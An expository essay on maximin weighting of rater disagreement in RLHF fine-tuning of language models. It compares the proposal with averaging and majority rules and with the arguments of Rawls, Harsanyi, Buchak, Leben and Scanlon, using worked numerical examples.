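# Giving the strongest objector all the weight: Rawlsian maximin in the fine-tuning of language models

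## What maximin weighting is and what it replaces

Maximin weighting is a proposed rule for settling disagreement among raters (or annotators), the people developers pay to help train a language model by judging its outputs. Raters often disagree about whether an output is acceptable, and most training methods follow the average or the majority. Under maximin weighting, when raters disagree strongly, the judgment of the one who objects most gets all the weight. The name is short for maximising the minimum, which means choosing the option whose worst-off person does best. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests the rule for judgments of harm. It cites the political philosopher John Rawls, whose difference principle requires that social and economic inequalities benefit the least advantaged most.

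Suppose five raters score two replies to the same prompt for acceptability, from 0 to 10. Reply A gets 8, 8, 8, 8 and 2. Reply B gets 6, 6, 6, 6 and 3, with the same rater giving both replies their lowest score. A has the higher mean, 6.8 against 5.4, and four of the five raters prefer it. The fifth finds A close to unacceptable and B only slightly better. Which reply should the model learn to give?

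### How human feedback trains a model

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of human writing. This leaves it prone to reproduce whatever that writing contains, including harmful material, so developers train it further, a process called fine-tuning. The dominant method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides it into four steps. First, annotators rank outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. Second, developers combine the annotators' judgments where several judged the same output. Third, a separate model, the reward model, learns from the combined judgments to predict a score for any output. Fourth, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to make outputs with high predicted scores more likely.

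One shortcut is to leave the language model as it is, generate several replies to each prompt and return the one with the highest predicted score. Another, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), drops the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. With either method, someone still has to decide what to do when raters disagree.

OpenAI's InstructGPT is an example of the usual answer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, who describe the system in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), hired about 40 contractors as labelers. The labelers first wrote example answers for the system to imitate, then ranked four to nine replies to a prompt. Each ranking gives 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. For each comparison, the reward model's training loss is −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where r is the predicted score of a reply and σ is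 the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the preferred reply's score rises above the other's, and the difference between the scores represents the log odds that a labeler would prefer one reply to the other.

The formula has no term for who made the comparison, so each reply gets a single score. Yet the labelers who produced the training data agreed with each other only 72.6 percent of the time, so on roughly a quarter of the comparisons a different labeler would have pushed the scores in the opposite direction.

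In what Coyne describes as a major trend, some newer methods replace the annotators with a language model that does the ranking, sometimes guided by written principles. Maximin weighting then has no objector to give weight to, unless the developer adds individual people's judgments back.

### Where disagreement disappears

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) identifies an implicit assumption in the pipeline that aggregating annotators' conflicting judgments recovers the true signal. If each reply has one true score and raters measure it with some error, outvoting one dissenter among five raters is sound statistics. But if the dissenter has noticed something the others missed, or holds a different and defensible view of harm, aggregation discards information.

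Some disagreement is lost when developers choose who will rate, and no rule for combining ratings can recover the objections of people who weren't hired. Coyne reports that when OpenAI picked labelers for InstructGPT, it counted it against applicants if they agreed with the researchers less than 75 percent of the time. Anthropic's early work did not filter workers on agreement.

Majority labeling is the crudest method. It records reply A as "the better one" and discards the fifth rater's vote. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, measured part of this loss by asking 20 Malaysian participants to mark each of three replies to a prompt as acceptable or not. For 85 of 107 prompts, at least two of the three replies had majority support, so a procedure that keeps only the top reply discards others that passed the same test. The study is small, with three people per prompt, and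 it counts only lost approvals. The same step can also lose objections, since a reply that two people accept and one rejects can win. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels, presents it only as a hypothesis that reward models inherit the problem, because its evidence covers a single boundary (hateful against merely offensive) in one dataset. It also notes that a two-to-one split may only mean that one annotator misread the post.

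Averaging keeps more information, because the fifth rater's 2 lowers A's mean from 8 to 6.8. But a reward model trained on this mean cannot distinguish a reply that four people like and one finds nearly unacceptable from a reply that everyone finds fairly good.

The loss is harder to see with pooled comparisons. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the annotator's identity "hidden context" because it affects the data but the reward model never receives it. They prove that a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks options by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average probability that people prefer it to the alternatives. A model fitted to numerical ratings by least squares converges on the mean rating instead. With only two replies, the Borda count is equivalent to a majority vote. Four of five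 raters prefer A, so the fitted score gap is the natural logarithm of the 4-to-1 odds, about 1.39.

If the fifth rater's scores change to 0 for A and 10 for B, the mean now favors B, 6.8 to 6.4, but the comparisons are still four votes to one and the gap is still 1.39. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a more realistic example, a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on their comparisons teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which slightly pleases the majority and badly hurts the students who needed to know about it. The case is hypothetical, but it illustrates a general theorem that no method can always recover average utility from comparisons alone. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests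 that RLHF is therefore likely to smooth away rare but important preferences, though this is again an expectation rather than a measurement. The problem is worse for maximin weighting, because the rule depends on whose objection is strongest and a comparison doesn't record how strong a preference is.

Raters sometimes record how strong their preferences are, but data processing then removes this information. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), "clearly better" and "slightly better" both count as one vote, and a tie counts as half a vote for each side. The resulting "soft label" for A in the example is 0.8, which preserves the fact that one in five raters dissented, but not who dissented or how much they minded. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) favours absolute ratings over two-way choices for recording fine-grained differences.

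Developers could not apply the rule to many datasets. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) tried to compare groups of annotators on four collections of human judgments but could not do so for two of them. PRISM assigns one participant to each conversation, so no two people rate the same item. HelpSteer2, in the form Jha examined, contains combined scores with no annotator identities. In MultiPref, which keeps individual labels, the two experts on an item disagreed 50.1 percent of the time.

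*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested how the method of combining ratings affects the finished model. In the study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated replies on five-point scales, and raters of the same reply differed in 85.3 percent of cases. The team built five training sets from the toxicity ratings, each treating disagreement differently, and fine-tuned seven models on each. Keeping every rating cut the toxicity score by 0.242 and averaging cut it by 0.229, a difference too small to separate the two. A majority vote cut it by 0.158, picking one rater per item by 0.146, and keeping only unanimous items by 0.039, probably in part because that leaves so little data. No training set used the harshest rating, so the experiment did not test maximin weighting directly. It does suggest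 that the plain average is a stronger baseline for maximin weighting than the majority vote.

### What Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose

The proposal is a single sentence in a long paper by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues: in cases of "significant disagreement", "one might even place all weight on the individual with ...". They first argue that majorities can overlook some harms, so a model trained on annotators' judgments will cause harm if most of them do not notice a form of discrimination. They then suggest that prioritarian approaches, which give extra weight to those who are worse off, or egalitarian ones may often be preferable for harmfulness judgments. They cite earlier work by Leben on self-driving cars, by Bakker and colleagues on consensus statements and by Weidinger and colleagues on the veil of ignorance, Rawls's device of choosing principles without knowing one's own place in society.

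The paper introduces maximin weighting with "one might even," which marks it as the far end of a range of options. It calls its arguments relatively brief and says they do not make a decisive case for any particular thesis. It also warns against confusing an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns several people's ratings into one judgment, with the social goal the rule is supposed to serve. On this view, ratings are information about what matters, and a developer should pick the rule that makes the best use of them. So the paper is not committed to the claim that the strongest objector is always right, or even has a right to prevail.

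The condition sets no threshold for significant disagreement, and the choice of threshold could matter as much as the rule itself. Counted by votes, the disagreement over reply A hardly looks significant, since four to one is close to consensus. Measured by the distance between the highest and lowest score, it is large, at 6 points on a 10-point scale compared with 3 for B. If the condition holds, the fifth rater decides; otherwise some other rule applies, presumably the mean, and A wins. On ratings like those of Ali and colleagues, a developer who treated any difference as significant would let the harshest rater decide more than four items in five.

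The same passage contains two other suggestions that are easy to mistake for maximin weighting. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would consider giving copyright holders a veto over models that reproduce their work. Copyright holders would have this veto because they own the work, regardless of how strongly they object. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest selecting the annotators whom a harm would most directly affect, which changes who rates but leaves open how to combine the ratings.

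### Three readings of "strongest dispreference"

A dispreference is a preference against an option, and its strength can mean at least three things.

On the **level** reading, the strongest dispreference is the lowest score, so the rule selects the reply whose lowest score is highest. A's lowest score is 2 and B's is 3, so the rule selects B.

On the **complaint** reading, the strength of an objection is how much the person stands to lose. A rater's complaint against a reply is the score they gave their favourite reply minus the score they gave this one. The rule picks the reply whose largest complaint is smallest. If the model gives A, only the fifth rater loses anything, and they lose 1 point. If it gives B, the other four lose 2 points each. The largest complaint is 1 against A and 2 against B, so A wins. A would still win if only one rater preferred it by 2 points, because the rule ignores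 how many people have a complaint.

On the **veto** reading, a strong enough objection removes a reply from consideration. If a score of 2 or lower counts as a veto, A is removed and B remains.

| Rule | Reply A | Reply B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 6.8 | 5.4 | A |
| Majority | 4 raters prefer it | 1 rater prefers it | A |
| Lowest score (level) | 2 | 3 | B |
| Largest loss (complaint) | 1 | 2 | A |
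| Veto at 2 or lower | out | stays | B |

So two rules that could both be described as following the strongest objection give opposite answers on the same ten numbers. The fifth rater is the least satisfied whichever reply the model gives, so the level reading selects the reply that rater prefers. The complaint reading selects the other reply because it is based on how much each rater has at stake in the choice, and the fifth rater has little.

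The veto and level readings agree here only because of where the veto happens to be set. A veto at 3 would strike out both replies, and a veto at 1 would strike out neither, leaving the decision to whatever rule comes next. The two readings can also conflict directly. If B is compared with a reply C that all five raters score 4, the level reading prefers C, because C's lowest score is 4 and B's is 3. A veto at 2 lets both through, and if the mean then decides, B wins by 5.4 to 4. A veto protects people only from the worst replies, whereas the level reading favors any gain for the least satisfied person, however much satisfaction everyone else loses.

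Comparing complaints also has a weakness, because the result depends on the point of comparison. *Quantifying Harm* (2022), a formal treatment of harm, measures a person's loss from a default, not from their favourite option. Suppose the default is an older model's reply that all five raters scored 5. The fifth rater then loses 3 points under A and 2 under B, while the other four gain either way. A now produces the largest loss, so B wins. *Quantifying Harm* begins from the sum of everyone's losses, but it also discusses a case where adding them up seems wrong, since most people think one premature death is worse than any number of moderate headaches. That intuition supports focusing on the largest single loss, but not obviously on the lowest score, because the person who loses most may not be the one who ends up lowest.

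The sentence from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues does not make clear which reading they intended. The reference to Rawls suggests levels, because the difference principle is about how the least advantaged fare, but the word "dispreference" fits complaints at least as well. A developer would have to choose between the two readings to implement the rule.

### The strongest objector and the worst-served group

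All three readings so far concern a single person. Much of the technical work that invokes Rawls or maximin is about groups, and the individual and group versions can differ as sharply as those based on levels and complaints.

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Bill Hibbard considers an early version of maximin for AI, in which an agent maximises the lowest utility that any individual human assigns to an outcome. He worries that an agent that acts only to help the least contented may not be politically realistic. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues brought maximin to language models in *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024). They justify their method by the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, which they state as maximising the minimum utility of all individuals, but their formula takes the minimum over subpopulations. Each subpopulation has its own reward model, and training aims to raise the score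 of whichever subpopulation fares worst.

In the running example this change reverses the result. If the first three raters form one group and the last two form another, the larger group averages 8 for A and 6 for B. The smaller group, made up of one satisfied rater and the objector, averages 5 for A and 4.5 for B. The smaller group has the lower average under either reply and does better under A, so maximin over groups picks A, while maximin over individuals picks B. If the objector forms a group alone, maximin over groups also picks B, so the objector's influence depends on how the raters are grouped.

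*MaxMin-RLHF* also differs from the proposal in how it treats individual questions. It averages each group's reward over all prompts before taking the minimum, so high rewards on other questions can make up for a group's low reward on a sensitive one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues write about particular cases of disagreement, where other questions cannot compensate. A later description in *MPO* (2025), which presents a competing method, is even further removed from individual people. It says that MaxMin-RLHF prioritises the worst-performing "reward dimension", which could be a quality such as helpfulness rather than any person's objection.

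Wu and Bodhwani (2026) show in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* how an average can hide a model's errors. In their example, two groups of equal size choose option A with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. A model that swaps the groups' answers still matches the overall rate of 0.5 exactly, but it gets both groups badly wrong. A group's average can likewise hide differences among its members. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity within demographic groups using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The values ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black raters, and were 0.38 for both women and men. With so much disagreement inside each group, a rule that protects the worst-served group can still let other members outvote that group's strongest objector.

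## The derivation from Rawls's difference principle

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Rawls in support of maximin weighting but do not explain how the rule would follow from his theory. Rawls wrote the difference principle for the main institutions of a society, whereas maximin weighting concerns something much smaller, one person's view of one reply. In *Rawlsian Contractualism and Healthcare Allocation*, Gibson notices a similar gap in health care, where philosophers discuss maximin as a rule for deciding who should get treatment. Gibson says that rule is loosely inspired by Rawls, but that its exact relation to his considered view is unclear.

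### What Rawls argued

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls asks which principles people would choose for their society if none of them knew who they would be in it. He calls this situation the original position. A veil of ignorance hides their class, talents, idea of a good life and even attitude to risk, so nobody can tailor the principles to their own advantage. The idea of an impartial standpoint is much older. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* finds it in David Hume, who conjectured that people set aside their own interests in imagination when they make moral judgments.

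The parties must decide how their society will distribute what Rawls calls primary goods, which help people whatever else they want from life: rights, liberties, opportunities, income, wealth and the social bases of self-respect. Rawls thinks the parties would agree on two principles. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if they are attached to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity, and only if they are to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. This last requirement, the difference principle, has the lowest priority, so a society may not give up liberties or fair opportunity to raise incomes at the bottom.

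In section 26 of the book, Rawls explains why people behind the veil would be cautious enough to choose these principles. He first illustrates maximin with a table of gains and losses. Someone must pick one of three options without knowing which of three circumstances will hold. The first option pays −7, 8 or 12 (in hundreds of dollars), the second −8, 7 or 14, and the third 5, 6 or 8. Maximin selects the third because its worst result is a gain of 5, while the other two could end in a loss. The third option also has the highest average, so the table doesn't show that following maximin can mean accepting a lower average.

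Rawls does not recommend maximin for ordinary choices. Following the economist William Fellner, he says that it suits situations with three features:

1. The person choosing cannot know how likely the outcomes are, or can make only very insecure estimates.
2. They care very little about what they might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The other options have outcomes that they could hardly accept.

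Rawls thinks the original position has all three features to a high degree. The parties have no basis for estimating their chances of ending up rich or poor. His two principles already guarantee them a satisfactory minimum, and a rival principle such as utilitarianism might justify serious restrictions on some people's liberty.

A few years later Rawls loosened the link between the difference principle and this rule for choosing under uncertainty. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) calls them "two very different things" and gives reasons for the difference principle that do not depend on the rule. Someone applying Rawls to a panel of raters could therefore borrow the difference principle, or only the argument for caution under uncertainty.

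### Putting raters in the place of social classes

The difference principle compares broad groups rather than individuals. Rawls suggests that the least advantaged group might include everyone who has no more than the average unskilled worker, or everyone with less than half the median income and wealth. Shenoy and Martin, in their formal account, likewise divide society into economic classes and compare a representative person from each. The comparison depends on how much someone in each position can expect over a lifetime, and one individual's bad luck barely affects this figure.

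Rawls's principle concerns the worst-off group, but maximin weighting replaces that group with a single rater. It gives full weight to the lowest score on each panel, even if the rater misread the reply. Methods such as MaxMin-RLHF are closer to Rawls in this respect because they protect the worst-served group. Unlike Rawls, who groups people by what they have, MaxMin-RLHF groups them by what they prefer.

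Using ratings instead of primary goods is a more serious change. Rawls chose primary goods partly so that a theory of justice would not have to measure satisfaction. In *Social Unity and Primary Goods* (1982), he compares someone who is content with a diet of milk, bread and beans with someone who is distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes. The second person may be much less satisfied on the same income, but Rawls holds that this gives them no claim to a larger share, because people can take responsibility for their tastes. A low rating may reflect the equivalent of an expensive taste, and we can't tell from the rating alone whether it does.

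Rawls also excludes some desires altogether. In *A Theory of Justice* he argues that the pleasure people take in discriminating against others gives them no claim on anyone. If a reply treats a religious minority with respect and one rater finds this disgusting, that rater could easily give the lowest score on the panel, and maximin weighting has no test for excluding that score.

The opposite error is also possible, because a disadvantaged person may not complain. In the hypothetical college-admissions chatbot of Siththaranjan and colleagues, the low-income students who need to know about the Pell Grant are among the least advantaged in Rawls's sense, but a student who has never heard of the grant cannot mark a reply down for leaving it out. A developer following the difference principle would consider how much money that student loses, while one following the lowest rating might never learn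 of the loss.

The third change is in scope. Rawls applies the difference principle to what he calls the basic structure of society, the major institutions that together distribute rights, opportunities and income. In the 1974 article, he says the criterion is not meant for small-scale situations, such as how a doctor should treat patients or a university its students, and he expects other principles to govern those. Judging a single reply looks much more like the doctor's decision than like designing a tax system.

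A defender of maximin weighting could answer that a model with hundreds of millions of users resembles an institution more than a doctor. This has some force, since one training rule shapes very many conversations. But the Rawlsian question would then be how the model, together with everything else in society, affects the prospects of the least advantaged. Letting the strongest objector settle each disagreement is at best one means to that end, and whether it works is an empirical matter. Rawls's higher-priority principles would also apply, so if a reply gives people information they need to exercise a basic liberty, another person's strong dislike of it would not be enough to remove it.

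### Whether a panel calls for the same caution

The case for caution might still apply if the difference principle does not. Suppose someone must choose between replies A and B from the running example without knowing which of the five raters they will be. The raters give A scores of 8, 8, 8, 8 and 2, and B scores of 6, 6, 6, 6 and 3. Whether the case for caution applies here depends on whether this person's situation has the three features that Rawls describes.

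The person choosing knows that A gives them a four-in-five chance of being well satisfied. Uncertainty is a better reason for caution about people outside the panel, because a developer can learn very little from five ratings about how often a reply will reach someone it could injure, or how badly it would injure them.

It is also implausible that the person would care little about gains above the minimum. B guarantees a score of only 3 out of 10, which few people would call satisfactory, and four of the raters evidently care about the difference between a 6 and an 8. Rawls could assume that people would care little about further gains because his two principles already secure liberty, opportunity and a decent income for everyone.

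Whether the remaining outcomes are hard to accept depends on what the reply contains. Anyone can live with A if it merely has a grating tone, but nobody should have to if it tells a suicidal reader how to die. Both objections may still appear as a 2 on a ten-point scale.

Even where an outcome really is intolerable, a veto on intolerable replies would give the same protection as maximin. Once the veto has removed those replies, the fear of an unacceptable outcome gives no reason to raise the lowest score from 3 to 4 regardless of how much everyone else loses. Rawls considered this kind of alternative for society as a whole, in the form of a mixed principle that guarantees everyone a minimum and maximises average utility above it. In his restatement of the theory (2001), he argues for the difference principle over this rival without using the maximin rule. Rawls's case for caution therefore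 supports a floor, but he needs different reasons to justify raising the floor as far as possible.

### Harsanyi's objection and Rawls's replies

The economist John Harsanyi used a veil of ignorance in the 1950s, well before Rawls's book, and reached a different result. In his version, each person assumes an equal chance of being anyone in the society and chooses whatever gives the highest expected utility. In a society of n people, expected utility is the sum of 1/n of each person's utility, which is the average. The equal chances are Harsanyi's way of giving everyone's interests equal weight. In the running example, his method selects A because it has the highest mean score, and it gives the strongest objector one fifth of the weight.

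In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), Harsanyi argues that maximin is unreasonable even when a person chooses only for themselves. Suppose someone in New York has two job offers. One is a tedious, badly paid job in the city, and the other is an interesting, well-paid job in Chicago that requires a flight. The plane could crash, so the worst outcome of accepting the Chicago job is death. A person following maximin would stay in New York, however safe the flight and however bad the New York job. Harsanyi adds that someone who uses maximin behind the veil acts as if they were almost certain to become the worst-off person in society.

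Another of Harsanyi's cases is about distributing a scarce drug. Two patients are critically ill with pneumonia, and there is only enough antibiotic for one. One is otherwise healthy, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months of life. The difference principle seems to require giving the drug to the cancer patient, who is worse off, while Harsanyi would give it to the otherwise healthy patient, who has far more to gain. The case counts against choosing by people's levels of well-being, but not against every way of giving priority to the strongest objection. The complaint reading supports Harsanyi's choice because the otherwise healthy patient has more to lose.

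Rawls can answer the hospital case by pointing to the limited scope of the difference principle, which he never meant to tell doctors whom to treat. In a postscript to his article, Harsanyi objected that it would be strange for the basic principles of morality to change with the number of people involved. Whether or not Harsanyi is right, a defender of maximin weighting cannot give Rawls's answer, because they want to apply the principle to the kind of small-scale case that Rawls set aside.

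Rawls also defends the choice made behind the veil. He denies that ignorance justifies assuming equal odds, because the parties have no evidence for any particular probabilities and their decision will bind them and their descendants. They must also be able to keep the agreement whatever position they turn out to occupy, and people may find it impossible to accept poorer prospects for life simply because others gain more. Rawls calls this problem the strains of commitment, and it does not require the parties to be unusually afraid of risk.

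These points carry over poorly to a panel of raters, because the proportions can be counted and nobody has to live with one reply for life. Rawls's appeal to reciprocity applies better. He starts from equal shares and asks those who gain from departing from equality to do so on terms that also benefit the least advantaged. Suppose all five raters score reply C at 4. Moving from C to A raises four raters' scores by 4 points each and lowers the fifth's by 2, so the four gain by making the fifth worse off. Moving from C to B lowers the fifth rater's score by 1. By this reasoning C is better than A or B, as the level reading also implies. This is probably the best Rawlsian argument for protecting the lowest score, although it treats equal satisfaction as the fair starting point, whereas Rawls starts from equal shares of primary goods.

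### How much caution is reasonable

Harsanyi gives the worst-off of five people one fifth of the weight, while maximin gives that person all of it. In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Buchak (2017) argues for a position in between. In her example, policy X leaves 20 percent of the population with a utility of 1, 50 percent with 4, 29 percent with 6 and 1 percent with 7, while policy Y gives everyone 4. X has a higher average, 4.01, but a much lower minimum.

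Buchak evaluates X as a series of steps up from the minimum. Everyone gets at least 1. The top 80 percent get 3 more, the top 30 percent get another 2, and the top 1 percent get another 1. A utilitarian multiplies each step by the share of people who enjoy it, and maximin ignores every step after the first. Buchak's method multiplies each step by a weight r(p), where p is the share of people who enjoy it. A cautious person gives proportionately less weight to benefits that fewer people receive. If r(p) = p², for example, the value of X is

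1 + (0.64 × 3) + (0.09 × 2) + (0.0001 × 1) ≈ 3.10.

That is less than 4, so a person with these weights prefers Y. They would switch to X if its gains for the better off were large enough, whereas someone using maximin never would.

The same method shows how extreme maximin weighting is in the running example. Reply A guarantees a score of 2, and four fifths of the raters get 6 more. With squared weights, Reply A is worth 2 + (0.64 × 6) = 5.84 and Reply B is worth 3 + (0.64 × 3) = 4.92. A still wins, even though the objector's share of the weight has risen from 20 to 36 percent. B wins only if that share exceeds two thirds.

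| | Harsanyi | Buchak | Rawls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being any particular person | Equal | Equal | Unknown |
| What the parties can compare | Everyone's utility on one scale | Everyone's utility on one scale | At least which group is worst off |
| Rule for choosing behind the veil | Highest expected utility | Expected utility with cautious weights | Maximin |
| Policy X or Y | X | Y (squared weights) | Y |
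| Reply A or B, if the rule applied to ratings | A | A (squared weights) | B |

Buchak justifies the parties' caution by appealing to how people make decisions for others. Suppose an acquaintance has hurt their shoulder, and a muscle spasm and a pulled muscle are equally likely. Heat would bring great relief for a spasm but intense pain for a pulled muscle. Ice would leave a spasm moderately painful and slightly ease a pulled muscle. A person could reasonably choose either treatment for themselves, but Buchak thinks they should choose ice for the acquaintance if they don't know which risks the acquaintance would take, even if they learn that most people would take the risk. She concludes that anyone choosing for others should adopt the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. This applies to the parties behind the veil because they are choosing for everyone.

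Buchak avoids maximin because she requires the attitude to risk to be reasonable. If a pulled muscle were extremely unlikely, heat would be the right choice even for the acquaintance. Someone who never drives because of the risk of an accident may have consistent preferences, but Buchak considers them unreasonable, much as Harsanyi considers it unreasonable to refuse the flight to Chicago. She does not calculate how much weight the worst-off person should get, and she assumes without proof that the parties have equal chances and can compare everyone's utility. The second assumption is demanding for ratings, because one rater's 2 may express a milder objection than another rater's 4.

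Buchak also distinguishes risk from taste. Someone buying ice cream for an acquaintance whose favourite flavour they don't know can reasonably be swayed by what most people prefer. If her argument applies to raters, it supports giving the objector extra weight in disputes about a risk of harm, but not in disputes about style.

### Leben's algorithm for self-driving cars

The philosopher Derek Leben applied Rawls's reasoning about social institutions to single decisions before anyone proposed doing so for language models. *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (Leben, 2017) considers a car that cannot avoid putting someone at risk. For each available action, the car estimates every person's probability of survival. It then chooses the action that a self-interested person would agree to from an original position. Leben follows Rawls in taking this to be the maximin choice.

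Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017), a summary of Leben's article, describes a case with one passenger and four pedestrians. If the car brakes and stays on course, it hits the pedestrians, and each of them has a 0.05 chance of survival. If it swerves, it hits a wall, and the passenger has a 0.01 chance. Anyone the car does not endanger has a 0.99 chance. The lowest chance of survival is 0.05 if the car stays on course and 0.01 if it swerves, so the car stays on course. The expected number of deaths is then 3.81, compared with 1.03 if it swerved. If the passenger had a 0.05 chance of surviving the wall and the pedestrians each had a 0.01 chance of surviving the collision, the car would swerve.

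Leben accepts that this result is counterintuitive, but argues that every moral rule produces some counterintuitive results if followed consistently. He also considers whether the algorithm gives people a reason to neglect their own safety, because it protects whoever is most likely to die. He thinks such dilemmas are too rare to outweigh the everyday benefits of taking precautions. That answer would not apply to raters, who face the choice on every item and lose nothing by giving a lower score.

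When two actions have the same lowest value, the 2017 procedure deletes every instance of that value and compares the next lowest. If it finds no difference, it chooses at random. Suppose one action leaves three people with survival chances of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.99, and a second leaves the same people with 0.05, 0.99 and 0.99. Deleting every 0.05 leaves 0.99 as the next lowest value in both cases, so the procedure chooses at random, even though the second action is far better for one person and worse for nobody. Leben (2019), in *Ethics for Robots*, therefore switches to leximin, which deletes one instance at a time. Leximin compares the first action's remaining 0.05 with the second's 0.99 and picks the second.

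The philosopher Geoff Keeling (2017) rejects the whole approach in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*. He points out that survival may be a primary good without a probability of survival being one. Rawls's parties choose how to distribute goods, whereas Leben's parties choose between gambles on a good. Keeling also draws on the Archimedean property from expected utility theory. Suppose someone prefers A to B and B to C. Under this property, there is some chance of C small enough that the person would risk it to get A otherwise, rather than take B for certain. Most people who travel by car accept trades of this kind. Maximin never allows them, because any chance of C, however small, makes C the worst possible outcome.

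Leben's switch to leximin fixes how ties are handled but does not answer this objection, because leximin still chooses by the worst outcome alone unless the worst outcomes are equally bad. In the 2019 book, he also predicts that cars that add up everyone's risk would have fewer collisions overall, while maximin cars might have fewer fatal ones. He suggests simulating millions of interactions to find out.

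Leben's algorithm is only a partial precedent for maximin weighting. Both compare individuals and apply to single decisions. But the car estimates an outcome for each person, on a scale that means the same for everyone, rather than asking how strongly each person objects. Leben does let people's stated preferences correct the estimates of what is good for them, but only to adjust a default measure of primary goods.

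Rawls's theory also offers other starting points. Brändle and Schmidt approach autonomous driving through public reason, Rawls's idea that citizens should settle political questions on grounds that all of them can reasonably accept. Public reason is a way to decide which rule should govern a car without requiring that the rule be maximin.

### When maximin in each system lowers the floor

Rawls's restriction of the difference principle to the basic structure also has a practical justification. If every institution protects whoever is worst off within it, the worst-off person in society can end up with less.

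Suppose two people, P and Q, both depend on two separate systems, and their positions in life depend on the total they receive. The first system can give them 3 each, or give P 2 and Q 9. The second can give them 3 each, or give P 9 and Q 2. Maximin applied within each system selects 3 each, so both people end up with 6. Under the other options, both would have ended up with 11. Applying maximin within each system therefore raises the minimum in each from 2 to 3 but lowers the minimum across society from 11 to 6.

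The effect depends on whether the same person is worse off in both systems. If P had 2 against Q's 9 each time, the unequal options would leave P with a total of 4, and protecting the minimum in each system would raise this to 6. Local maximin therefore works best when the same people are repeatedly disadvantaged. It does badly when different people are worst off in different systems and their gains elsewhere would have made up for their losses. Fine-tuning a language model to defer to the strongest objector on each prompt could therefore leave every rater less satisfied overall, if each is sometimes the objector but usually in the majority.

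A similar problem arises over time, as an example in Leben's book shows. A robot chooses between two actions, one that leaves the worst-off person with a payoff of 4 and one that leaves them with 5. The first action opens a path whose next two worst payoffs are 7 and 5. The second can be followed only by actions with worst payoffs of −8 or −33. A robot that used maximin one step at a time would take the 5 and could then do no better than −8. Leben therefore applies leximin to whole paths, and the path of 4, 7 and 5 has the highest minimum (the book labels a neighbouring path as the winner, apparently by mistake).

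Leben refuses to expose someone to a terrible harm at one stage even if doing so benefits them in the long run, so he looks at the lowest point on a path rather than its total. This limits the argument about separate systems. Adding up gains and losses makes sense for replies that are a little too blunt or too cautious, but no number of helpful answers on other topics compensates a person for a reply that leads to their death.

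### From the worst-off person to the strongest complaint

Thomas Nagel's essay *Equality* (1979) is a better source for the complaint reading than Rawls. Nagel looks for outcomes that are in some sense acceptable to each person separately. When interests conflict, no outcome is fully acceptable to everyone, so he proposes choosing the one that is least unacceptable to the person who finds it most unacceptable. This is very nearly the rule that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe. It does not need a veil of ignorance, since everyone knows who they are and can ask for a justification from their own point of view.

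T. M. Scanlon develops the idea in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), a defence of his theory, contractualism. He argues that an act is wrong if it would violate principles that nobody could reasonably reject. To test a principle, Scanlon compares individual objections to it with individual objections to the alternatives, and does not allow many small objections to add up to a large one. In his best-known example, an accident traps Jones, a worker, under electrical equipment in the transmitter room of a television station. Jones is receiving painful shocks, and the only way to free him is to interrupt a World Cup match that huge numbers of people are watching. Scanlon says that the station should rescue Jones at once, however many viewers there are, because no single viewer's disappointment is as serious as Jones's pain.

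Jones is in the worst position and also has the most to lose, so his case does not separate levels from complaints. Leben's car case doesn't either, because everyone in it has a 0.99 chance of survival under whichever action is better for them, so the person with the lowest chance is always the person who loses most. The running example does separate the two, because the raters' best options differ so much. The fifth rater gives neither reply more than a 3, while the other four give A an 8. The fifth rater therefore has the lowest score but the smaller complaint, losing 1 point if A is chosen, while each of the others loses 2 if B is chosen. An argument based on justifiability to each person therefore favors A.

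Moving to contractualism removes one of the main obstacles to the derivation, which is explaining why a principle for social institutions should govern individual replies. Scanlon's theory is about how individuals should treat one another, so it applies to a doctor with two patients as readily as to a government. A defender of maximin weighting would need different data, however, because a single low score does not show what a rater loses. Each rater would have to score all the replies the model might choose between.

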